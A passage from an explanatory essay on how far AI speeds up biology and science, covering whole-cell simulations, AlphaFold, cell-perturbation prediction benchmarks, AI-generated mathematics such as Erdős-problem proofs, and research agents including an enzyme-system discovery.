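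Karr's team also deleted genes one at a time, and the model was right 79% of the time about whether the bacterium could live without them. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* counts 382 of the 525 genes as essential, so calling every gene essential would be right about 73% of the time, only about 6 percentage points below the model.

The model's mistakes were more useful. In a follow-up study, researchers compared the predicted growth of strains that each lacked one gene with their real growth. Where the two disagreed, they worked out how fast certain enzymes would have to work for the two to match, then measured the enzymes' actual speeds. The measurements confirmed the predicted speeds, and some differed from the published values by a factor of up to 10,000.

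*Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* describes a contest to identify a modified version of the model and reports that each simulated cell cycle took about a day on one processor core. At that speed, trying every combination of parameter values is impractical. With ten unknown parameters and ten possible values for each, it would take ten billion simulations, or 27 years on a million cores.

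Later models covered more complex organisms. A model of *E. coli* includes 1,214 genes, over 40% of the well-understood ones, and more than 19,000 parameters, all measured. Georgouli and colleagues report that the measured speeds of the cell's protein-making and RNA-making machinery were too low to produce its measured growth rate, so either some of the measurements are wrong or the model lacks something important. A yeast model covers all 6,447 genes. Of the genes it predicted to be essential, 70% were, compared with 28% for the simpler model it was developed from, but some of its parameters had to come from other organisms.

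### A minimal cell in space and time

JCVI-syn3A is a bacterium whose makers stripped its genome down to 493 genes, close to the fewest it can live on. Even in a cell this simple, the functions of 91 of the 452 protein-coding genes, about a fifth, were still unclear in 2019, according to *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell*.

In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated this cell's whole life cycle, including where its molecules are. An earlier model treated the cell as a well-stirred mixture. In the new one, molecules have to move through a crowded space to meet, while the DNA moves and the membrane grows. Chance affects these encounters, so every simulated cell is different. The model also predicts how unequally a dividing cell splits its contents between its two daughter cells.

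*Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that simulating one 105-minute cell cycle took six days on two graphics chips, about 80 times longer than the cycle itself. The average length of the simulated cycle was within two minutes of the real one. This agreement is a weaker test than it seems, because the researchers used images of real cells to constrain growth and repeatedly refined the simulation against experiments. The model also matched other measurements, including how long RNA messages last and how many ribosomes (the machines that make proteins) a cell has.

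*Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell*, from the newsletter Plenty of Room, lists several gaps in the model. The model leaves out groups of ribosomes that read the same message together, so it makes too little protein. The researchers had to add a small artificial force to pull the copied chromosomes apart, or the cell wouldn't divide. They also had to combine data from different bacteria.

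A computer a million times faster would finish a cycle in half a second, but the simulation would have the same gaps. According to the newsletter, computing cost is the second-biggest problem, after the lack of data. A rough calculation supports that order. Each simulated cell took about 250 chip-hours. A human cell may have 50,000 times the volume and takes about a day to divide. If computing time grew in proportion to both, one human cell cycle would take around 170 million chip-hours, or ten weeks on 100,000 chips. That would be extravagant but possible for the largest AI companies. However, nobody has made the measurements that such a simulation needs.

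### Why AlphaFold worked

The biggest success of computing in biology came from a narrower problem, finding the shape a protein folds into. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it can attach to. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, there would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> possible shapes, far too many to try them all.

One alternative is to simulate the physics of folding. D. E. Shaw Research built a special supercomputer for this, and in 2011 it reported simulating the folding of 12 small proteins, none longer than 80 amino acids. Most human proteins are several times longer. DeepMind's AlphaFold instead learned from examples to predict a protein's final shape, and the second version, in 2020, was accurate enough for many purposes.

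Having a sharply defined answer made the problem easier to solve. For most proteins, an experiment can establish where each atom is, and a program can measure how far a prediction is from that. Biologists had also been depositing structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and by 2020 it held around 170,000. AlphaFold's training examples had cost about $17 billion to produce, based on the archive's estimate of about $100,000 per structure.

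A second kind of data came from evolution. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 touches a negatively charged one at position 80. If a mutation makes position 12 negative, the two repel each other and the protein may stop working, unless position 80 becomes positive. Related species will therefore tend to have opposite charges at the two positions. When many related sequences show such matched changes, the positions probably touch, even if they are far apart in the chain. AlphaFold's accuracy dropped substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. Cheap DNA sequencing had produced the necessary sequences in enormous numbers, so in this case high throughput in the laboratory did help.

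The field also had a blind test of progress, a contest called CASP. Every two years since 1994, its organizers have asked researchers to predict unpublished protein structures from the proteins' sequences. In 2020, AlphaFold's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's was 2.8.

Much of the improvement came from a better method. On the hardest proteins, the first AlphaFold scored just under 60 out of 100 in 2018, and the redesigned version scored 87 two years later. The archive hadn't grown nearly enough in between to explain the gain. The new version didn't need extraordinary computing power either, since training took about 11 days on 128 of Google's AI processor cores.

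AlphaFold is strong evidence that pattern-finding can solve problems in biology that theory couldn't. But it mostly predicts one fixed shape for each protein, and many proteins work by moving. In 2022 Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested it on proteins that switch between two shapes, and 94% of its predictions matched one shape but missed the other. It also gave confident predictions for the positions of only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, partly because many stretches of protein have no fixed shape.

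AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, to one another and to drug-like molecules. Its predictions for drug-like molecules are less accurate when the molecules bind in ways unlike those in its training data, which makes it less useful for finding new kinds of drugs. Even a perfect model of a drug bound to its target doesn't show what the cell will do once the target is blocked.

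### Predicting the effects of DNA changes

DeepMind's AlphaGenome, released in 2025, takes a stretch of up to a million DNA letters and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how actively different kinds of cell read each gene. A researcher can change one letter, run the model again and compare the results. This is useful because most of the inherited differences that geneticists have linked to common diseases lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, where their effects are hard to predict. In DeepMind's tests of such changes, AlphaGenome matched or beat the best competing models in 24 of 26 comparisons. Training one copy took four hours and half as much computing as DeepMind's earlier model, Enformer.

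AlphaGenome still has trouble with stretches of DNA that influence a gene from more than 100,000 letters away, and DeepMind hasn't designed it to make predictions from a person's whole genome. In 2023 two research groups tried this with earlier models of the same type. The models predicted differences in activity between genes much better than differences in the same gene's activity between people. They often got the direction wrong, predicting that a gene would be more active than average in people in whom it was less active.

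### The perturbation task

A virtual cell is meant to predict how a cell behaves and how it responds to perturbations, such as a drug or the silencing of a gene. Most current models predict only how gene activity changes. Researchers measure gene activity by counting the RNA messages from each gene in thousands of single cells. The measurement destroys the cell, so they can't compare the same cell before and after treatment and instead compare treated cells with untreated ones.

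The models' developers hoped to repeat the success of language models. They trained networks on gene activity from millions of cells, expecting the networks to learn how genes influence one another, and then trained them a little further on perturbation experiments. Networks pretrained on such broad data are called foundation models.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five of them (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other neural networks, GEARS and CPA. Three of the foundation models weren't designed for the task, so the team added a simple component that turned their output into predictions. The data came from leukaemia cells in which an earlier team had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. Ahlmann-Eltze's team trained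 each network on the results for all 100 single genes and 62 of the pairs, then tested its predictions for the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs.

They compared the networks with two baselines, or deliberately simple methods. One always predicts that nothing changes. The other adds the effect of gene A to the effect of gene B:

predicted activity = activity with A + activity with B − normal activity.

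Gene activity is measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose each step is a doubling, and a gene normally measures 5, rising to 6 with A and 7 with B. The additive baseline, which uses no data on pairs, predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 for A and B together.

All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. The result was the same with other measures of error and other selections of genes. The researchers probably didn't run the networks badly, since they asked the original developers to check their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA do worse, so the team kept the original version.

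The additive baseline can't predict interactions, in which a pair of genes has an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Interactions are often what biologists most want to find. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 of them among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%, and the baseline did well partly because they are so rare. But none of the networks was better at finding interactions than the baseline that predicts no change, which, unlike the additive one, can flag pairs whose effects don't add up. The networks rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and when they did, they were usually wrong.

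For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT were much the same whichever perturbation the researchers had applied to the cell.

The team then tested predictions for perturbations of single genes that the networks had not been trained on. No network consistently beat either a simple linear model or the simplest baseline, the average response to all the perturbations in the training data. A linear model trained on perturbations of a different type of cell gave the best results. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped only slightly. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues acknowledge that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, which may behave unusually because they carry many mutations.

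Wong, Hill and Moccia, who work at the drug company Pfizer, also found a simple baseline that beat the leading networks (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, 2025). *Systema* reports that averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT across ten datasets.

### Whether the tests hide real gains

Defenders of deep learning reply that the usual tests measure the wrong thing. Suppose that silencing a gene changes the activity of 20 out of 1,000 other genes by one unit each. Model A predicts no change, so its squared errors add up to 20. Model B predicts all 20 changes but is off by 0.2 on every gene, so its squared errors add up to 1,000 × 0.04 = 40. Model B scores worse, even though only its predictions would show a biologist which genes respond.

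*Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that measures which favour the average response also encourage networks to collapse towards it, and that better-calibrated measures change the results. The argument is sound, but it doesn't vindicate the models that Ahlmann-Eltze's team tested, because those models also failed to find interactions, where predicting the average brings no advantage.

The first Virtual Cell Challenge showed how hard it is to choose a good measure of a model's predictions. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, ran the contest in 2025 with a top prize of $100,000. Contestants received measurements from about 220,000 human stem cells, covering 150 silenced genes, and had to predict what silencing other genes would do. The score combined three measures. Any result worse than the baseline counted as zero, so a team could do very badly on one measure to do better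 on the others. Contestants found mathematical transformations that raised their scores without making the predictions more realistic, so a high score on these measures was weak evidence that a model predicted cells well. The organizers added a prize for the best result across seven measures.

*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models and three baselines on many measures. One test was to predict how immune cells from donors not in the training data would respond to a signalling protein. All nine reached a correlation above 0.9 between predicted and measured changes, but only about 35% of the 50 genes they predicted would change most were among the 50 that did. For pairs of genes not in the training data, this figure was below 20% for every model, even when the data included both genes separately or in other pairs.

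Two of the nine models, one of them a baseline, correctly predicted about 81% of the time whether unfamiliar drugs would make affected genes more or less active, but the changes they predicted were less than a third of the real size. The ranking of the models also depended heavily on the measure. In a ranking that combined the tests on unfamiliar cell lines and donors, the additive baseline came third, behind two neural networks.

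*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. On most datasets, predicted gene activity correlated with measured activity at more than 0.95, but the highest correlations came from perturbations that had almost no effect, where a model can score well by describing an untreated cell. One network, PerturbNet, was better than the rest at finding the affected genes. No method could reliably predict the response of one cell type from that of another, which a drug company would need to do to estimate a compound's effect on the liver from tests on cancer cells.

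Newer models may be doing better. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, trained a network to predict the whole group of treated cells rather than an artificial match for each untreated cell. In experiments that silenced genes in four types of human cell, it recovered about 40% of the affected genes, compared with 4% for an additive baseline and 23% for STATE, the strongest competing network. But the additive baseline's squared error was about 14 times as large as CPA's, so it may have been too weak a comparison. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues made the same criticism of the baselines in earlier papers. On a large set of drug experiments, the additive baseline found slightly more of the affected genes than SCALE did.

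Chen and colleagues also used SCALE to choose cytokines (proteins that immune cells use as signals) that should have clearly different effects. They then tested these on blood cells from three donors and found the differences the model had predicted. This is better evidence than any score, since it shows that a model can help someone choose an experiment. But three donors is a very small sample, and a team that didn't build the model needs to repeat the result. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that it is still unclear whether foundation models beat simple methods, and recommends choosing the measure according to what the prediction is for.

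A generally capable AI system might use what it has read about biology to make up for the weaknesses of specialized networks. In *CellChain*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions based on real experiments.

| Question | Choices | Chance | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How badly do cells need this gene? | 3 | 33% | 57.5% |
| Which signalling protein caused this response? | 4 | 25% | 75.5% |
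| Which of two cell lines is more sensitive to this drug? | 2 | 50% | 70.8% |

The best models clearly did better than guessing, though the researchers had made the first and last questions easier by leaving out borderline cases. Giving the models more kinds of biological evidence didn't consistently help, and a relevant measurement helped more reliably. On the drug question, the models did 13 percentage points better when each cell line came with its own record of responses to other drugs than when the researchers swapped the two cell lines' records.

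### What a snapshot can't reveal

Some missing measurements can't be replaced by any amount of computing. Suppose that two cells make the same protein. The first makes 10 units an hour and loses it at a rate of 1, meaning that the amount lost per hour equals 1 times the amount present. The second makes 100 units an hour and loses it at a rate of 10. Each cell reaches a steady level when losses equal production:

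steady level = production rate / loss rate.

The steady level is 10/1 = 10 units for the first cell and 100/10 = 10 units for the second. A biologist who measures only this level can't tell the two types of cell apart, even after measuring a million more cells. In the simplest model, even the random variation from cell to cell is the same for both types.

A time course tells them apart. If both cells start with none of the protein, the amount after t hours is

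P(t) = steady level × (1 − e<sup>−loss rate × t</sup>).

| Time | Slow production and loss | Fast production and loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.95 | 6.32 |
| 30 minutes | 3.93 | 9.93 |
| 1 hour | 6.32 | 10.00 |
| 5 hours | 9.93 | 10.00 |

The difference matters to a patient. If a drug stops production completely, the first cell still has 3.7 units of the protein an hour later, while the second has practically none. A model trained only on steady levels can't predict this, because the information isn't in its data. It could make a good guess if it knew how quickly cells usually break down similar proteins, but someone would have had to measure that first. A clever system can also work out which measurement would settle the question, in this case a single one after six minutes. Intelligence can therefore greatly reduce the number of experiments, but some are still needed.

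### How much data might be enough

Several organizations are now trying to supply the missing data. Tahoe-100M, a public dataset from the company Tahoe Therapeutics, contains measurements of more than 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines treated with 379 drugs at several doses. It is hundreds of times larger than the leukaemia dataset that Ahlmann-Eltze's team used. Biohub, the research organization funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, has a $500 million programme to produce data for models of cells.

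Even these efforts cover only a small fraction of the possible experiments. The gene-silencing data that Chen and colleagues used had a median of 80 cells per perturbation. At that rate, testing all 200 million pairs of human genes would take 16 billion cells, or 160 times as many as Tahoe-100M, and would cover only one type of cell at one moment. Most pairs probably don't need testing, because their combined effect is roughly the sum of the two separate effects. A model that could predict which pairs interact would make most of the experiments unnecessary, but the networks in the 2025 study couldn't do that.

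The kind of data seems to matter as much as the amount. In the 2025 study, training on perturbed cells helped considerably more than training on undisturbed ones. Mao and colleagues added datasets to a model's training one at a time. One addition improved the average result on all six measures they reported, while another, from the same original study and the same type of cell, made all six worse. A network can learn differences between experiments as if they were biological differences. When the team first adjusted the data, using untreated cells as a common reference, accuracy in predicting whether genes would become more or less active rose from 57% to between 61% and 63%.

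Developers of language models can use scaling laws to estimate how much a model will improve with ten times as much text. Nobody has a well-tested formula like this for models of cells, so Biohub can't know beforehand whether $500 million will buy enough data.

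## AI systems that carry out research, since 2023

People use models such as AlphaFold to answer one kind of question. Since 2023, researchers have also built AI systems that do parts of the research. Most of these are agents, in which a language model works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as databases, programs it writes or, in a few cases, laboratory robots. Agents read and calculate far faster than people, so their results are a fairly direct test of what that speed achieves.

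DeepMind's FunSearch, from December 2023, was an early success. A language model wrote short programs, another program ran and scored them, and the model wrote new ones based on the best. One task was to choose as many points as possible in an eight-dimensional grid, three points wide in each direction, without any three lying on a line. Lines that leave the grid on one side come back in on the other. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, and the previous record was 496. A run took around a million attempts. This is search in Newell and Simon's sense, with a language model generating the candidates, and it worked because a computer could score each attempt quickly.

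### Open Erdős problems

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, replied that he marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. Finding them was useful but added no new mathematics.

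By the summer of 2026, AI systems had solved several famous Erdős problems, but nobody outside the companies knew how often the systems failed. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list the gaps in the evidence, most of them from a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often don't disclose what the attempts cost or how much people helped. Parts of a solution may also already exist in the literature.

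The research organization Epoch AI therefore built a test with fixed rules. Bloom chose 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026, picking those that seemed most interesting and difficult. Each AI model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

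In the first round, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes attempts with larger budgets and a varying setup, in which Astra solved three more. The table covers all of Astra's attempts at these five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
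| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two have this property. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 give 15 different sums. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also give 15 different sums, and their largest number is 7 rather than 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>. A computer can find small sets by trial and error, but no finite list of examples could refute the conjecture, because the fraction might be tiny. Astra needed an argument that covers infinitely many sets, which fast calculation alone can't supply.

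Together, these attempts cost over $220,000 and produced two and a half times as many solutions as the official run, which cost about $20,000. Each successful attempt was cheap, but most of the money went on failures, including 172 attempts at problems that Astra never solved. Nobody could tell beforehand which problems it would solve.

It is harder to say how much of this work was new. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that experts may need a long time to tell a significant idea from a repackaged one. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques led to solutions to other important problems. This is good evidence that AI systems can make valuable connections between distant subjects, as Swanson hoped to do with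 medical papers.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, that cover 372 groups of mathematical results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That is about one group of results for every 11 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems in its set had solutions by 29 October, many of them from this release.

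One of the boldest claims concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which states that the important zeros of a function closely connected with prime numbers all have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians already knew that the real part lies between 0 and 1, but they had not excluded any strip of fixed width next to 1. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that this would mean "an instant Fields Medal" for a human, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Mathematicians hadn't confirmed the claim when the manuscripts came out.

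Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because of a wrong sign. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others.

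By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Translating a proof into Lean can take more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. AI is also reducing the work of translation. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company Axiom used agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about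 7,654 pages, into 16 million lines of checked code.

A Lean check also guarantees only that the code proves the statement written in the code, so people still have to check that the proof answers the right question. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the proof in the paper, though Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. The critical blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that a later OpenAI proof, about the theory behind particle physics, establishes a weak form of the result, which the official problem description excludes.

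Some experts can't follow the manuscripts. One mathematician tried to read the paper on a favourite problem of his and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). This matters more to a mathematician who hopes to use the ideas elsewhere than to someone who only needs to know whether a statement is true. AI may also help people understand the work. Within hours of the release of the particle physics proof's code, other groups were using agents to write explanations of it.

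### Cheap and costly checks

Mathematics suits these systems because a wrong proof does little harm. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik 2026, written with Ada Fang and three others) contrasts mathematics with biology. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a candidate solution as soon as another program produces it, so a system can generate and score enormous numbers of them. In biology, each test is slow and expensive, and its result is only partly informative.

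A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a proof checker takes a minute per idea and makes no mistakes, while a laboratory takes three weeks to test each batch of 50 ideas. The laboratory test passes 80% of correct ideas and 5% of incorrect ones.

| Share of ideas that are right | Ideas tested per right one | Time with proof checker | Time in laboratory | Chance that an idea which passes in the laboratory is right |
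|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 17 hours | 60 weeks | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1.7 hours | 6 weeks | 14% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 10 minutes | 3 weeks | 64% |

Speed can make up for poor judgement much more easily in mathematics than in biology. A machine that produces mostly bad ideas will still find a right one within a day if it uses the proof checker. In the laboratory, it would need more than a year, and almost every idea that passed the test would be wrong.

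This is a reason to expect better judgement, rather than more speed, to be especially valuable in biology. In this example, a system that raised the share of right ideas from one in 1,000 to one in ten would save over a year. But good judgement would also be harder to learn in biology than in a game. AlphaZero learned from millions of games with definite results, while Zitnik and her co-authors note that a system for biology has to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

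### A hypothesis in two days

In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, in which several agents propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a kind of tournament. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried it on a question whose answer his team had found but not yet published. Certain pieces of DNA that move between bacteria turn up in many species, and biologists didn't know how they got into all of them. After years of work, his team had found that these pieces build their own protein shells and attach tails from various viruses. The tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter. In two days, the co-scientist produced the same explanation as its top-ranked hypothesis.

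News reports said the co-scientist had done in two days what had taken people a decade, but it had a 2023 paper in which Penadés's team had already reported that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The team had assumed that this happens only inside a cell that the virus has also infected. Penadés told *New Scientist* that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system put them together.

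The system made a connection that specialists had missed for a while, possibly because it ignored an assumption that had held them back. But researchers had spent most of the decade on experiments. These produced the facts the system read and confirmed its top-ranked hypothesis, which would otherwise still have needed testing.

### Reading, planning and testing in biology

Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse, went further because its makers tested its ideas after it proposed them. They asked it how to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It reviewed 551 papers in 30 minutes and suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste. Human researchers tested several of the drugs it proposed, and two improved this ability in cells, according to Hindustan Times. Robin analysed the results and suggested what to do next.

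Reading the papers at 20 minutes each would take a person about 184 hours, or between four and five working weeks, so the fast reading saved roughly that much time. One of the two drugs, ripasudil, was already used in Japan to treat glaucoma, another eye disease, but Robin's makers knew of no earlier proposal to use it for this one. Clearing waste in a dish doesn't show that a drug will preserve sight. As with AI-designed drugs, only trials in patients can test that, and the disease develops over years.

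Biomni, a more general assistant from Stanford University, gives a language model access to hundreds of biological databases and programs. In one example, it analysed 458 files from wearable sensors in less than an hour, which its makers estimated would take a person 60 hours. Scientists also successfully carried out an experiment it had designed to copy a piece of DNA. In ten tests of this kind, experts rated its instructions at about 4.5 out of 5, similar to those of human experts, according to *A Research Agent for All Biology*.

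Much of Biomni's ability comes from its tools. In diagnosing patients from complete genomes, Biomni was right about 85% of the time, while the language model Claude 4 Sonnet was right 5% of the time on its own. Luebbert's team found something similar when it asked several agents, including a version of Biomni, to collect viral genetic sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models weren't accurate enough to build a reliable dataset, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% with a small program dedicated to searching the database. The improvement came from a better method rather than a more capable model, and someone had to notice the problem and write the program.

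OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a model to robots to find a way to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture without living cells. The model suggested recipes, the robots tested them, and the results went directly back to the model, which used them to suggest the next set. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 reaction conditions and reduced the estimated cost per gram to 40% below the study's benchmark.

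This experiment was about as close to chess as biology gets, because robots could test thousands of recipes in a round and each test gave the model a number to improve. Testing every recipe would still have been impractical. A mixture of ten ingredients, each at one of five concentrations, has nearly ten million possible recipes, and 36,000 tests would cover less than 0.4% of them. The model therefore had to choose well which recipes to test. But a conventional optimization program can also learn from earlier rounds, so we can't tell from the result alone how much the language model's knowledge of biology contributed. The 40% saving is useful but much smaller than a tenfold improvement.

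The Virtual Biotech, also from Stanford, uses AI agents to analyze existing medical evidence. One agent divides a question among specialist agents for fields such as genetics and clinical trials, and another reviews their methods and claims. In its largest analysis, agents read the records of about 37,000 clinical trials in about six hours. One person spending ten minutes on each trial would have needed about three working years.

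Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* reports an analysis of 55,984 trials. It found that drugs' progress through trials and their rate of side effects were linked to how specific their targets are to certain cell types. This could help companies choose better targets, and hardly anyone would have read so many records by hand to look for the link. But the link is a correlation in past trials. For example, drugs with specific targets may mostly treat certain diseases, and something else about those diseases may explain the difference. *Science* has published the work, and the system's developers say its analyses produce hypotheses that still need testing.

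### 950 agents and an unknown enzyme system

The discovery of an enzyme system, announced by Anthropic in September 2026, comes closest to testing the popular view, because AI agents searched a huge quantity of raw biological data with little human guidance and noticed something that people seemed to have missed. About 950 agents running on Anthropic's Claude model spent 21 hours searching DNA sequences for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and selected 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

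One Claude agent found a series of short DNA repeats next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. One gene codes for a reverse transcriptase and the other for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, but Claude appeared to be the first to identify the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic calls these systems ARTs.

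The search was fast mainly because many agents worked at once. In 21 hours, 950 agents worked a total of almost 20,000 hours, or about ten working years for one person. According to the same report, an expert could have done this sorting in weeks or months. If so, the agents used far more working time than an expert would have. An hour of an agent's time is not really comparable to an hour of a person's, but these figures are not evidence that each agent was better at the job than a biologist.

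Noticing the repeats was pattern-finding, but it depended on existing knowledge, because repeats of this kind were already well known when the agents began their search. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) notes that scientists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. That was in 1987, when nobody knew what it meant. Biologists needed about 20 years to show that it protects bacteria from viruses, and another five to turn it into a tool for cutting DNA at chosen places. The first medicine based on it was approved in 2023.

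People gave the agents their initial instructions and carried out all the laboratory experiments. Those experiments suggest that ARTs may be programmable, as CRISPR is, but nobody knows what ARTs do. Feng Zhang of MIT, who helped pioneer CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in comments that Anthropic released. Other scientists had not reviewed the results when the company published them.

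Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the *New York Times* that his team had studied the same system for four years. The team hadn't published its findings but had used Claude regularly for three years and given it important information about the enzyme, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*. Mestre asks whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or partly from his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of ARTs, that it hadn't trained Claude on what users typed, and that its biologists had no access to those records.

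Outsiders can't settle this, because they can't inspect Claude's training data and the Copenhagen team hadn't published its findings at the time. Anthropic's account may well be right, since researchers often discover the same thing independently. Anthropic's chief executive also mentioned that a Stanford team had described a similar but distinct system. But if the Copenhagen team's account of its own work is accurate, human biologists had already found the system, so the agents did something specialists can do, but much faster.

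A better test would use several systems that biologists have discovered but have neither published nor typed into a chatbot. Researchers could then count how many of these systems the agents find, and how many of the agents' other suggestions are worthless. Tao's complaint about mathematics applies here too, since readers can't tell from one announced success how many searches failed.

### Judging what matters

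Agents can also do the technical work well and still reach a conclusion that experts reject. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested this by giving agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. AI research is a favourable field for agents, because they can run most experiments on a computer without waiting for anything to grow. Two cases are very few, and authors may be biased towards their own approach, but the results suggest that poor judgement can limit progress even where experiments are fast.

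An AI system can, in a sense, make a discovery without its developers recognizing the importance of the result. In December 2026 *New Scientist* reported that one of OpenAI's proofs in theoretical computer science also solves a harder problem than the one the company had set its model. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University was among the outside researchers who noticed this after publication, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*.

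AI may change which questions scientists ask if it makes some much easier to answer than others. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Qianyue Hao and others used a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a nearly 5% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. This is probably because AI works best where there is already plenty of data, so it draws scientists towards the same well-studied problems.

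The comparison can't prove that AI caused these differences, since ambitious scientists in busy fields may be quicker to adopt new tools. Most of the papers used older kinds of machine learning, not agents that read literature from every field. A 5% narrowing seems acceptable if useful results increase greatly, but papers and citations aren't a good measure of useful results. The narrowing could matter more in biology, where the diseases that most need new ideas are often those with the least data.

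## Estimates since 2024 of how far greater intelligence would speed up biology

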